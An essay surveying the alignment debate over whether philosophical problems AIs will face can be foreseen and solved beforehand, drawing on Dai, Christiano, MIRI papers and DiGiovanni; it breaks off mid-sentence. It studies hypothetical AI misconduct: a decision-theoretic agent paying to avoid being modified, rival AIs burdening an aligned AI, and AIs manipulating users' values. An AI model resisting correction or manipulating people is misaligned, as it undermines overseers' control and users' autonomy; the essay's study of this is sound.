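# Can the philosophical problems that future AIs will face be predicted and solved in advance?

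## The claim, where it was made, and the terms it needs

Advanced AI systems may have to make decisions that depend on unsettled philosophical questions. An AI that negotiates for its users needs some view of what a fair bargain is, and an AI that redesigns itself needs some view of which changes would leave its values intact. People disagree about such questions and have no agreed way to resolve them. For at least a decade, researchers in AI alignment (the work of getting an AI to try to do what its developers or users want) have argued over whether anyone can predict these questions and answer them before the AIs are built, and how bad it would be if nobody can.

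Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a long-time writer on AI risk, briefly stated the sceptical position in early 2017. He thought it "unlikely we can predict all the important/time-sensitive philosophical problems" that AIs will face, let alone solve them all in advance. He had three kinds of problem in mind. The first was bargaining and coalition formation, where AIs with different goals divide resources or merge into a joint system. The second was self-improvement. Suppose rival AIs become more capable by adopting new learning algorithms that don't fit the scheme that keeps your AI aligned. Your AI can either adopt them and put its values at risk or fall behind. The third was problems that nobody can name yet, and Dai thought there were probably some.

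### How the claim came up

Dai made the claim in the comments under a post by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked mainly on the theory of how advanced AIs would reason. Her post described a disagreement between MIRI and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano wanted to find ways to align the "messy" kind of AI that large-scale training produces, while MIRI wanted to understand intelligence well enough to build something more principled. The post was apparently published by 16 February 2017, when MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned an earlier post on this subject.

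In his opening comment, Dai said he was more pessimistic than either side on two counts. He thought people would need more help and protection than Christiano or MIRI supposed before they could work out what they really value, and he doubted that aligned AIs could keep pace with unaligned ones. Several replies later, he added the claim about foresight as a disagreement he had forgotten to list.

Dai was responding to a thought experiment of Taylor's, in which an AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can, and after 100 years asks the people what to do next. Such an AI needs no philosophy of its own, because it only has to guard the box and wait. Dai objected that it might not get to wait. Other AIs would have strong reasons to form coalitions and merge, because a merged system wastes less and can overpower whoever stays outside. Unless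 the AI's makers had worked out in advance how to merge safely, or the AI could do the philosophy itself, it would merge badly or lose.

Christiano thought that simple bargaining arrangements would probably be enough, and that people could treat bargaining as a separate problem from alignment. Dai replied with his sentence about foresight. Christiano's suggestion would make sense if bargaining were the only problem of its kind, because a few specialists could work on it separately. But Dai argued that there are an unknown number of similar problems, and nobody can assign specialists to a problem that nobody has thought of.

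Dai and Christiano had already had a shorter exchange in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a September 2016 post about AIs that infer what people want from how they behave. Dai expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to gain much from AI, since people barely understand what they are doing when they do it and may not recognise a correct answer when they see one. In reply, Christiano disputed an older argument, that people must resolve a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because they would have to lock in the answers at that point. (Lock-in means that a decision or value becomes fixed, so that later insight cannot change it.) He accepted that ignorance might still do some harm, for example ignorance of how to trade haste against the risk of extinction, how to deal with the possibility of strange physics,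 or how to bargain effectively, but he guessed that the harm would be modest.

Christiano used "AI control" to mean alignment in his 2016 and 2017 comments in these threads. The phrase now usually refers to measures that keep an AI from doing harm even if it is working against its operators.

### What makes a problem philosophical, and what gives it a deadline

A question is "philosophical" here when people have no agreed method for answering it and no test that would settle it. This depends more on the state of the question than on its subject. Many very hard questions are not philosophical in this sense. An open conjecture in number theory may remain unsolved for a century, but mathematicians know what a proof would look like and can check one when it comes.

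Dai argued in the 2017 thread that without checks such as proofs or controlled experiments, people's thinking tends to diverge, as it does in politics and religion. His two examples were how expected utility maximisation (choosing whatever has the best probability-weighted outcome) applies when several parties bargain, and what priors (the probabilities a reasoner starts from before seeing any evidence) are or ought to be. He considered people still confused about both ideas, even though they are decades old and have been studied mathematically at length. He thought metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed, was even less well understood. People knew almost nothing about philosophical reasoning, in his view, except that some human brains carry it out and that it sometimes seems to make progress.

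The boundary between strategic and philosophical problems is blurry. Much of bargaining is purely strategic, and better information or more computing power helps with it. The philosophical part is whatever would still be open to argument once all the facts were known.

A philosophical problem is time-sensitive when an AI must act on it by some date and a wrong or late answer does lasting harm. Most philosophical problems, such as whether numbers exist, have no such deadline. Even population ethics, which asks among other things whether adding more happy people makes the world better, might be able to wait a very long time, provided nobody forecloses the options meanwhile. Deferral, which means leaving a question to later people or to AIs, is sensible when the question can wait but harmful when it is time-sensitive.

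Suppose an AI manages resources for a group of people, and another AI proposes that the two sides pool what they have. Together they would produce 100 units of value. Alone, the group would produce 20 and the other side 50. The other AI offers the group 30 of the 100, permanently and irrevocably, and the offer expires tonight.

Whether an offer of 30 is fair depends on the theory of fairness. An even split of the total would give the group 50. An even split of the extra 30 units gained by cooperating would give it 35, and a division in proportion to what each side could produce alone would give it a little under 29. The offer is therefore slightly generous by the third theory and too low by the other two. The second and third theories also depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal, and arithmetic can't show whether a fair split should depend on that.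 Signing would give the group more than the 20 it would get without a deal, but an AI that signs anything better than its disagreement point will get an offer of 21 next time, and the other side may well have noticed this. The group would like a few years to think it over, but waiting past tonight amounts to refusing.

The AI in this example is loyal and tries as hard as it can to do what its users want. They want a fair deal but don't know what that is, and aligning the AI with them doesn't settle the question. Christiano allowed for this kind of problem. He called an AI "benign" if it was not actively optimising for something bad, and he said that a benign AI might still let its users' deliberation go wrong through lack of competence. He hoped that such an AI would protect its users' option to deliberate later. The example stipulates that they lose this option, and how often that would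 happen in the real world is one of the main things in dispute.

### Four questions that look like one

"Can we solve these problems in advance?" contains four questions. Can anyone list the problems? Can anyone solve them? Do they have to be solved before powerful AI exists? And should people solve them, or AIs, or both?

These questions can easily have different answers. People have listed the puzzle about priors for decades without solving it, so listing a problem doesn't guarantee solving it. People could also, at least in principle, solve problems without listing them. Someone who understood philosophical reasoning thoroughly enough could build that understanding into an AI and let it deal with whatever came up. A problem that people could both list and solve might still not need solving in advance, if a well-behaved AI could keep the situation stable while they worked on it. Who does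 the work depends a good deal on when it is done, because powerful AIs can't help before they exist.

Dai's sentence combines listing the problems, solving them and doing so in advance. Because of the word "all", the sentence, strictly read, is true if people miss a single important problem, which is why Christiano could easily agree with it. It is harder to establish how much damage the missed problems would do.

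### Five ways it could go right

Two years after the exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, collected the ways he could think of for AI to turn out well in this respect, together with some that other people had suggested since. The post assumes that everything else about the AI goes well. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* starts with three routes:

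1. People answer all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI, which then solves the problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans and has them do the philosophy.

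Dai said that two later suggestions had made him slightly more optimistic:

4. Everyone coordinates to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on the open questions, perhaps with help from AIs.
5. AIs stay corrigible, meaning that they remain open to correction by their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until the answers come. Enough users care for the future to be mostly good, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

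In the comments, Dai said he thought people would fairly likely need the long pause to last at least a hundred years, and that strategically a hundred years is not very different from a million. Either way, the main actors would have to agree on limits and keep to them for longer than anyone now alive will live, which would be hard to coordinate.

Only one of the five routes, programming in all the answers, depends on a complete list of problems. So the 2017 claim, even if it is entirely correct, rules out only that route. Dai needed further premises to justify pessimism, and he gave them in the 2019 post: competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination, and what he called human safety problems, roughly the ways people's own values and judgement can fail under manipulation or in unfamiliar conditions. He concluded that it seems hard to reach any of the five outcomes without something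 going wrong.

Time-sensitive problems mainly threaten the two later routes. The hope for corrigible AIs depends on ignorance causing no disaster in the meantime, and an offer that expires tonight is a small example of how that condition could fail. A pause would remove such deadlines by stopping the activity that creates them, but it would begin only some time after AI arrives, and problems that arise before then would still need answers.

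A commenter called Shmi dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had never called it complete, and that if people look for solutions for some time and find only difficult ones, this is evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi granted this but offered a counterexample from physics. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, runs into a mathematical inconsistency that seemed fatal, and Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach for years. Other physicists found ways to work around it, and the theory became the most precise in physics even though the inconsistency remained. Perhaps alignment could also succeed without first resolving its philosophical problems.

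The list had three entries until other people thought of two more, which gives Shmi some support. But anyone who believes we can't foresee all the problems should probably also believe we can't foresee all the solutions. This is a reason to be less confident in the pessimistic conclusion, though it offers little guidance on what to do.

Another commenter, William_S, asked what standard the philosophy has to meet, since solving it well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy even if doing so for the best possible future is hopeless. Dai conceded a significant chance that people get lucky in this way, but he didn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should count on it.

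People tend to give one of three answers. Some think that, with enough effort, people can solve enough of these problems before powerful AI arrives. Others, including Dai, think people cannot, and that this is dangerous because AIs will have to act before anyone has good answers. A third group, including Christiano, agrees that people cannot but thinks this matters little, because most of the problems can wait and mistakes on the rest will probably do little harm.

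## The view that enough can be settled first

Some people think enough philosophy can be done before powerful AI is built. In the older version of this view, a great deal is needed, because an AI's first design fixes its answers to questions of value and rational choice, and its builders must get those answers right before they switch it on. In a newer version, the first AIs that people trust with such questions need only approach them in the right way.

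### Values that freeze

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, stated the assumption behind the older version in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He expected a careless project to produce an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Each change would make it more capable, but some might also shift its values. Once the AI was clever enough to guarantee that further changes would preserve its values, those values would "freeze (forever)". A careful project would choose the AI's values and have that guarantee from the start, and it would hold through a billion self-modifications in a row.

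Frozen values are a disaster only if they are wrong and nobody can intervene later. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter from MIRI, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) took seriously the possibility that nobody could intervene. They asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. If people don't have a complete and consistent set ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone proposes to it and never change its mind.

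Muehlhauser and Helm then considered what a machine with similar powers would do if it followed various moral theories. A machine that maximises pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. One that minimises human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly, and one that satisfies human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Philosophers have found no fully satisfying moral theory in several thousand years, so Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that another fifty years would be enough.

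The genie takes every instruction literally, and the chapter considers a single AI with no rivals. Both simplifications help the argument. Rival AIs might restrain one another, and current language models are far better than this genie at understanding what people mean, though understanding it is not the same as caring about it.

Yudkowsky wanted the builders to specify a procedure that works out, roughly, what humanity would agree on after much more reflection, and then gives the AI those values. He insisted that programmers were not meant to finish ethics themselves and type in the result. Robin Hanson, an economist who was debating him at the time, replied that a preference for the outcome of such a procedure is still the builders' own preference, and that other people might see imposing it as an act of war. The procedure also still requires someone to settle philosophical questions beforehand,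 including what counts as reflection and how to combine the views of people who still disagree after it.

### Why an AI might keep a bad theory of choice

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, another MIRI paper, that we shouldn't count on a clever AI to find and repair the mistakes in its own reasoning. Their main example was causal decision theory, which recommends whichever action would cause the best results.

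Suppose an agent that follows this theory must play a one-off game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent treats its copy's choice as something it can't affect. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

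The agent can foresee this. If it can rewrite itself before it is copied, it will make itself a cooperator, because this will cause both players to cooperate. If it gets the chance only after it is copied, it will refuse, because rewriting itself no longer affects the copy. The agent therefore corrects its behavior only for situations that begin after the correction.

Soares and Fallenstein showed how someone could exploit the gap. A researcher has obtained the agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows this and still has time to change itself so that it never pays. A researcher who could predict this change from the original code would not release the virus.

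But the agent doesn't make the change, because the researcher is predicting its behaviour from code obtained earlier, and the agent believes it can't affect that prediction. If the researcher expects it to pay, the virus will come anyway, and paying will be cheaper than refusing. Under some assumptions, the agent would even spend up to 49 million dollars to avoid being modified, because it expects the modification to cost it 50 million.

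Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against a perfect copy. Those theorists might also say that the agent is right to refuse the modification, so the example can't settle which theory is correct. Nor does any real system follow causal decision theory as exactly as this agent does. But the example does show that an agent that judges changes to itself by its current theory can improve indefinitely and still keep the part of that theory that other people consider a mistake.

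### Christiano's objection to lock-in

Some people doubted early on that the builders had to get everything right at the start. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of an October 2013 discussion, published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In it, Yudkowsky argued that an error in the part of an AI that controls self-modification could "twist the future purpose of the system", and he thought that builders probably couldn't add safety to a finished system. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought instead that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in the process they can add it. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard found MIRI too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values.

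In the 2016 comments under Stuart Armstrong's post, Christiano objected that building an AI needn't commit anyone to answers. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, explained how this could work. The builders could define the AI's values by reference to a later investigation, such as one carried out by digital copies of human minds. They would need to understand in advance what an AI's values are, in terms general enough to represent conclusions that nobody expects, but they wouldn't need to know the conclusions themselves.

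Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, an undated post, applied the same idea to rational choice. Normally, we would tell an AI to choose the action *a* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid do(a)],$$

the expected value of the world *w* that results if it does *a*. To use this formula, someone has to decide what "if it does *a*" means, which is exactly where theories of choice disagree, and what probabilities to give to possible worlds. Christiano proposed a different quantity, *U′*(*a*), defined as how good he would judge the action *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected *U′*. It doesn't know what he would conclude, but it can estimate this and act sensibly while it remains unsure.

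If it works as intended, an AI like this would avoid the trap that Soares and Fallenstein described. It would judge a change to itself by what people would say about it on reflection, so it would have no reason to defend its original theory of choice. Christiano still saw one reason to study decision theory now: the internal structure of advanced AIs might depend on it in ways that are hard to predict. He wasn't convinced that this ruled out delegation.

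I think the objection refutes the claim that builders must have all the answers. They still have a smaller job, because the AI needs some way to estimate what people would conclude, including on questions where it will never get feedback, and someone has to define what makes a process of reflection "idealised".

### What the first trusted AIs pass on

The newer version of the view starts from this smaller job. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, a post from June of that year, supposed that people succeed in aligning very capable AIs. These AIs would still face decisions that they can't undo, in areas where nobody has any experience. It sounds sensible to have them become wiser first, but DiGiovanni asked what "wiser" would mean here. He picked out what he called wisdom concepts, which meet two conditions:

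1. Our views about the concept affect what we would count as a catastrophic mistake.
2. Nobody can clearly and objectively verify that one view of it is more correct than another.

He illustrated the difficulty with an imagined conversation between two copies of an aligned AI that excels at every task with objective feedback. They are discussing acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate, each acting on its reasoning about what the other would do. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that estimate. The first replies that they work, but what counts as working depends on the principles. It then cites its good forecasting record, and the other asks why that record should carry over to a case like this. They consider delegating the question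 to more copies of themselves, but humans have already delegated it to them. Finally, they decide to idealise their developers' views, but they don't know what "idealise" means.

Deferral can't go on forever, so at some point an AI has to work with the attitudes it already has. Those attitudes will also shape its successors, whether it modifies itself or builds new AIs. DiGiovanni concluded that people can't leave all the thinking about these concepts to AIs, because the first AIs given the job need suitable attitudes from the start. The irreversible decision may be able to wait for centuries, but those attitudes need to be in place when people hand the questions over.

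Good behaviour on checkable tasks wouldn't show that an AI has suitable attitudes. Two AIs could have identical records in mathematics, programming and forecasting but treat uncertainty differently. One gives a precise probability to every claim, however remote from evidence, and acts on it. The other thinks that some claims warrant no precise probability, and avoids irreversible bets on them. Training that rewards correct answers would treat the two alike, since they differ only where there is no answer to check. Yet they might make opposite decisions about an acausal trade. Tests of how an AI reasons might reveal the difference, but someone would still have to judge which AI was reasoning better. DiGiovanni allowed that a fully aligned AI might have the right attitudes by definition, but we can't infer that an AI is fully aligned because it is capable and hasn't tried to take over.

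DiGiovanni thought a large population of digitally copied humans might be a safer choice than AIs, but pointed out that somebody would have to choose the humans, again without a test of who does philosophy well. Competition could also spread philosophical views among people for reasons that have little to do with the merit of the views.

### The topics on the list

DiGiovanni named eight areas in which attitudes might matter, and didn't claim that the list was complete:

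- Metaphilosophy: when to trust an intuition, and which changes of mind are progress and which are manipulation or drift.
- Epistemology: what makes a belief rational, beyond avoiding bets that are certain to lose. Evidence may say little about how a distant trading partner behaves, so the starting assumptions do most of the work.
- Ontology: what sorts of things are basic. If an agent is an algorithm that runs in many places, and not one particular machine, some kinds of acausal trade make more sense.
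- Unawareness: how to decide when you haven't thought of some possibilities at all, as opposed to thinking them unlikely. Nobody can average over outcomes that they have never conceived of.
- Bounded reasoning: what standards apply to agents with limited computing power. An ideal reasoner might need an exact probability for everything, but it doesn't obviously follow that a limited one does.
- Anthropics: what to infer from the fact that you exist and observe what you do. The answer affects which other agents seem worth cooperating with.
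- Decision theory: whether to assess single actions or whole policies, and what it means to make a commitment. Safe Pareto improvements, proposals for bargaining without destructive conflict, depend on what a party would otherwise have done, which is hard to define.
- Normative uncertainty: what to do when you aren't sure which of these standards is right. If two theories of probability recommend opposite actions, using either of them to choose between the two begs the question.

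Most of his examples involve acausal trade. He said this was only because he knew that subject best, but readers who doubt that such trade will ever matter will probably find the list less urgent than he does.

### An AI bound by its own definition of wisdom

One of his examples shows how an AI could go wrong while trying to stay open-minded. The AI wants the benefits of a commitment, such as leaving others nothing to gain by threatening it, but it knows it may be wrong about a lot. So it commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its starting self would have wanted.

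To use this rule, the AI has to define "maximally wise" by choosing the hypotheses it can consider, its principles for setting priors, and its ontology. This leaves a lot of room for improvement, because the AI can discover new hypotheses or better principles for setting priors and revise its plans to match.

Later it comes to doubt Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief consists of probabilities that a reasoner updates on evidence by a fixed rule. It no longer thinks in terms of priors, but its definition of wisdom requires them, so its commitment binds it to a theory it has rejected. Suppose it must now decide whether to sign a permanent agreement that it has almost no evidence about. It may now think that no probability is justified and that it should decline, but the wise Bayesian described in its commitment would pick a prior, calculate an expected gain and sign.

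The AI could have defined wisdom more loosely, as whatever it later comes to endorse. That would avoid this trap, but other agents could rely on the commitment much less, and even a change of mind caused by manipulation would count as wisdom. DiGiovanni regarded how to specify such revisable commitments correctly as an open problem. The danger is still lock-in, but to a rule for revising answers rather than to a particular answer.

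### Whether a list of topics is enough

When DiGiovanni's post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, a commenter called the list "not a bad checklist" but thought it mostly distilled what the forum already discussed. DiGiovanni replied that he hadn't said the forum overlooked these topics, except for unawareness and alternatives to standard Bayesian epistemology, which he considered badly neglected. He had written the post because the reasons for thinking about the topics on the list before handing over to AIs didn't seem obvious.

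That is a fair defence of the post, but the comment raises a difficulty with treating the list as a forecast. The list records where one community has looked, and its headings are so broad that almost any future surprise would fit under one of them, so they are little help in predicting what will happen. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai (2013) already thought that people could largely foresee the kinds of problems involved in building an AI that makes the best use of the universe, but he doubted that they could anticipate every particular one.

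Identifying a general topic can still help when nobody has predicted the particular problem. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice worries about conflict with Bob and commits to accept any offer above 20 per cent. She hasn't thought of a negotiating policy, proposed by Yudkowsky, that she would have preferred and that would have strengthened her position. Studying the topic of unawareness wouldn't have taught her the policy, but it might have persuaded her to leave her commitment open to revision, and that would have been enough. The newer view depends on such cases being common, so that good general attitudes carry over to problems nobody listed. This is plausible, but so far the support for it comes from invented examples.

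No one knows how much preparation would be enough, either. DiGiovanni left the priorities for later work, though he suggested that high-level thinking about some concepts might be enough. He also asked what minimum specification would be good enough to lock in, given the effort of refining it further, and how anyone could tell. By his account, no objective test settles such questions, so people could stop too early without noticing. Some preparation is probably better than none, because training will give the first AIs some attitude towards these questions whether or not anyone has chosen it. How good that attitude must be depends on how long people can still correct the AIs after handing the questions over to them.

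## The view that they cannot be settled first and that this is dangerous

Wei Dai doubts that people will have long to correct anything. His comments of 2017 and *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* contain, between them, a case with five premises:

1. A good long-run future depends on answers to philosophical questions that people find hard.
2. Philosophical progress is slow and its results are hard to check, so people won't have most of the answers when powerful AI arrives.
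3. Some of the questions will come with deadlines.
4. People can't foresee all of the questions.
5. Rivals won't wait while anyone looks for the answers.

People who hold this view conclude that AIs will probably have to act on important questions before anyone has good answers, and that some of the mistakes will be permanent.

This conclusion follows only if the questions matter, philosophy is slow, and some of the questions have deadlines. If wrong answers did little harm, nobody would have to worry about them. If philosophy were quick, people could answer each question when it came up, and without deadlines they could take as long as they liked. The premise that people can't foresee all the questions strengthens the case but isn't essential, because people who had a complete list but couldn't answer the questions in time would be in nearly the same trouble. So Dai's 2017 claim about predicting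 all the problems is the part of his argument that he could most easily give up.

The premise about rivals explains where most of the deadlines come from and why the parties can't simply agree to abolish them. Other things could also create deadlines, such as a user ordering an AI to do something irreversible, but those deadlines would probably be fewer and easier to remove.

The case also assumes that AIs won't be good enough at philosophy to answer these questions themselves. Dai has admitted that his specific arguments for this are not very strong. He relies more on the burden of proof. He argues that dismissing the worry would require high confidence that AIs, or people working with AIs, will find such problems easy, and he doesn't see how anyone could have that confidence yet. This is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that things will probably go wrong.

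Suppose an AI could turn a galaxy into computers that simulate billions of people. This might be the best available use of the galaxy if those people have experiences and adding happy lives makes the world better, but it would be a total waste if they have no experiences. Dai thought that people couldn't know what they really value without getting population ethics and the philosophy of consciousness right, and an AI acting for them on this scale would need to know what that is.

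### Why he expects philosophy to be slow

Dai's evidence in 2017 was the decades-old confusion over expected utility in bargaining and over priors.

Expected utility theory describes a consistent agent's preferences with numbers, but the numbers have no natural unit. If you double all of an agent's utilities, it still makes exactly the same choices. This causes no trouble until two agents, A and B, want to merge. They might build a successor that maximises

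$$w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B,$$

but the theory doesn't tell them what the weight *w* should be, and rescaling either agent's utilities changes what any given weight means. To fix the weight they need some further principle of fairness, and people disagree about those, as in the example of the offer of 30 units out of 100.

Priors raise a similar problem. Bayes' rule specifies how a reasoner should change its probabilities when evidence comes in, but not which probabilities it should start with. One proposal, the universal prior, gives a hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-n}$, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and no language is obviously the right one. The choice hardly matters when evidence is plentiful,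 but it can decide the answer when evidence is scarce, as it is for the behaviour of distant superintelligences.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described how he stopped believing that Bayesian probability and the universal prior more or less solved the philosophy of science. Around the age of 20, he ran into puzzles about what to believe when someone might copy you or make you forget things. Probability theory seemed to rest on decision theory, so he turned to decision theory at about 25, found it just as hard, and had moved on to metaphilosophy by 35. At 45, he reported that he wasn't making much progress on it by himself. Nobody had found a workable approach to metaphilosophy by 2017, when Dai guessed that even after someone did, it would take many decades to understand metaphilosophy well enough to build it into an AI.

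This evidence is fairly thin, since it consists of two examples and one man's career, and it is partly Dai's own judgment that the problems remain unsolved. Few people have worked on these questions with AI in mind, so a much larger effort might make faster progress. Still, the examples are well chosen. Both questions have precise mathematics around them, so if precision were enough to settle a philosophical question, they should have been among the first to be settled.

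Dai blamed the lack of experiments and proofs, which lets people's reasoning diverge. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and a careful person gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody can detect them, the chance that the whole argument is sound is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. Mathematicians can check a proof and repair a bad step, so two who start with opposite hunches usually end up agreeing. Philosophers often have to judge a step by whether it seems right, so people with different intuitions will accept different steps.

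They will also choose different arguments to think about. Dai has compared a philosophical debate to a tree of arguments, counterarguments, and further replies. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies. Nobody can read the whole tree, nobody knows how much of it is enough to read, and philosophers who have read the same part often draw opposite conclusions.

Dai's 2017 examples, politics and religion, don't support this very well, because people hold political and religious views partly out of loyalty to a group. He gave a better example years later, Sleeping Beauty, when someone suggested that philosophers argue mostly to signal group membership. In this puzzle, someone is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss, can't remember any earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. People disagree about the answer, even though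 choosing one doesn't seem to signal membership of any group.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought the remedy was more contact with reality. The commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and that someone who builds a company or an institution will clear up more philosophical confusion than someone who thinks hard in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter mentioned practical decisions, one's own values and why people do what they do. Experience probably helps with those, but it is much less clear how running a company could test a theory of priors.

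### Rivals that don't have to wait

Christiano had compared philosophical hurdles to destructive technologies. He argued that if the main actors can coordinate well enough to keep anyone from using a terrible weapon, they can also keep anyone from acting on bad philosophy. Dai replied that the two cases differ in who benefits. Almost every AI, aligned or not, would lose if someone used a technology that wrecks everything, so these AIs have reason to prevent it and only need to work out how.

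Suppose two AIs have equal resources. One is aligned with a group of people, and the other has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A third AI offers each of them a merger. The paperclip maximiser estimates how many paperclips the merged system would make and answers at once. The aligned AI has to determine whether the merged system would still serve what its users value, including values they haven't worked out yet. It can't tell, so it asks them, and they need a year to think.

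During that year the other two AIs merge, pool what they know and stop duplicating each other's work. When the users finally answer, the offer may be worse or gone, and their AI faces a stronger competitor. The next problem, perhaps a new learning algorithm that might disturb its values, delays it again. Small differences in growth compound quickly. If the AIs that don't wait grow by 10 per cent a month and the one that waits grows by 5 per cent, they will be about three times its size after two years.

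The unaligned AIs therefore have no reason to join a pact under which everyone waits for humans to decide. They do better by going ahead among themselves. They also have no reason to help people with the philosophy, since a good answer would only speed up a competitor. They have some reason to make the aligned AI face as many hard questions as possible, so that it must either guess or fall behind.

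Vladimir Nesov objected to the assumption that unaligned AIs know what they want. An AI whose values differ from human values can still have complex ones. If it came out of a messy training process, its goals may be complicated and disorganized, and working out what it would want on reflection could take as long as it would take simulated humans to decide what they want. Nesov mentioned the extreme case of an AI whose values are encrypted. Such an AI might itself lose the race, and might welcome an agreement to wait.

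Nesov's point weakens the argument considerably, because the AIs that companies now build come from large-scale training and don't resemble a paperclip maximiser. But the problem remains, because an AI with tangled goals may not care about reflecting on them and could just act on whatever drives it has. If there are many AIs, competition favours those that don't stop to think, at least until their haste ruins them. The argument requires only a few such AIs, provided they are strong enough to force the others to keep up.

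This view also depends on power being fairly evenly spread. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described an unnamed acquaintance who expects the first AI of human-level generality to gain a big lead. On the acquaintance's view, if that AI is aligned, its makers can quickly create digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them, and the lead means nobody has to hurry.

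Competition among people could create deadlines even if every AI were aligned. In the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai told Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, that competing companies will have to give users what they ask for, because an AI that makes its users stop and reflect would lose customers to one that does as they say. Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with the people overseeing the AIs, and that governance would keep reckless users from doing much harm to everyone else. But he agreed with Dai that so much power might corrupt the overseers. Nesov's objection does not apply to this version, because humans are the ones acting hastily.

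### How good the answers have to be

None of this is alarming if rough answers are good enough. William_S had suggested that people might easily solve philosophy well enough for a pretty good future, and Dai conceded that they might get lucky. They disagreed partly about what counts as a loss. Dai takes seriously the possibility that our decisions could influence universes much larger than our own. If they can, a galaxy full of happy people might be a tiny fraction of what was possible. William_S still called that a pretty good future. He agreed that having so much value at stake is a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not that a decent outcome is hopeless without great progress. Dai's example of getting lucky was that influencing those larger universes might turn out to be impossible or not worth doing, in which case people would lose nothing by never solving the problem.

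His other answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that even a pretty good future requires people's values to survive contact with very persuasive AIs, some of which may do damage unintentionally. A corrigible AI that is unsure what its users want is supposed to ask them. But if it asks whether they want it to remove their capacity for grief, and explains the considerations well, the question may change what they value before they answer. Shah replied that a cautious AI could hold back risky questions until it and its users had worked out a theory of how values get corrupted. Dai doubted that caution would be enough, since people can want to be careful without knowing how.

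To protect people from manipulation, an AI would have to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and nobody can say in general how to do that. So even modest aims seem to require some hard philosophy, though it's unclear how much. People already resist a lot of manipulation without any theory of it, but they haven't yet had to deal with anything much cleverer than themselves.

Shmi had called Dai's list of routes to success an argument from lack of imagination, but one of Shmi's own examples supports Dai. After their successes with electromagnetism and the weak force, physicists tried to apply quantum theory to gravity in the 1950s and 1960s, and nobody expected them to have made so little progress half a century later. Shmi's opposite example, quantum electrodynamics, shows that people can sometimes work around a foundational problem. But physicists knew that their workaround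 was good because its predictions matched experiments extremely well, and someone who works around a problem in ethics or decision theory has no such evidence.

### Why metaphilosophy or time, and not a longer list

If Dai's premises are right, solving a few more problems in advance doesn't help much, because each takes decades and each solution covers only the problem it was meant for. An understanding of philosophical reasoning would also cover problems nobody has thought of yet, and an AI that had it could answer questions as fast as its rivals could raise them. Dai also chose to work on philosophical reasoning because he thought it was less likely to make things worse than any other AI-related topic he could work on.

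He also thought that people can't safely leave metaphilosophy for AIs to work out. Metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy will be bad at it too, and may meanwhile be speeding up technology. Shah didn't see why a corrigible AI would fail to help with it. He pointed out that if metaphilosophy is too hard even for an AI, that is hardly a reason for people to start on it now.

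The problem may also have no solution. The commenter who recommended building companies suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would look into it. Another reader argued that this would make the work more urgent, because if there is no right method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand control to something cleverer. The first commenter found this reasonable but thought the practical step was to gain time.

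Time has the same advantage as metaphilosophy, in that it helps with problems nobody has listed. Dai has argued that short delays are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because a good future may require people to solve several problems and not just one. He illustrated this with the function

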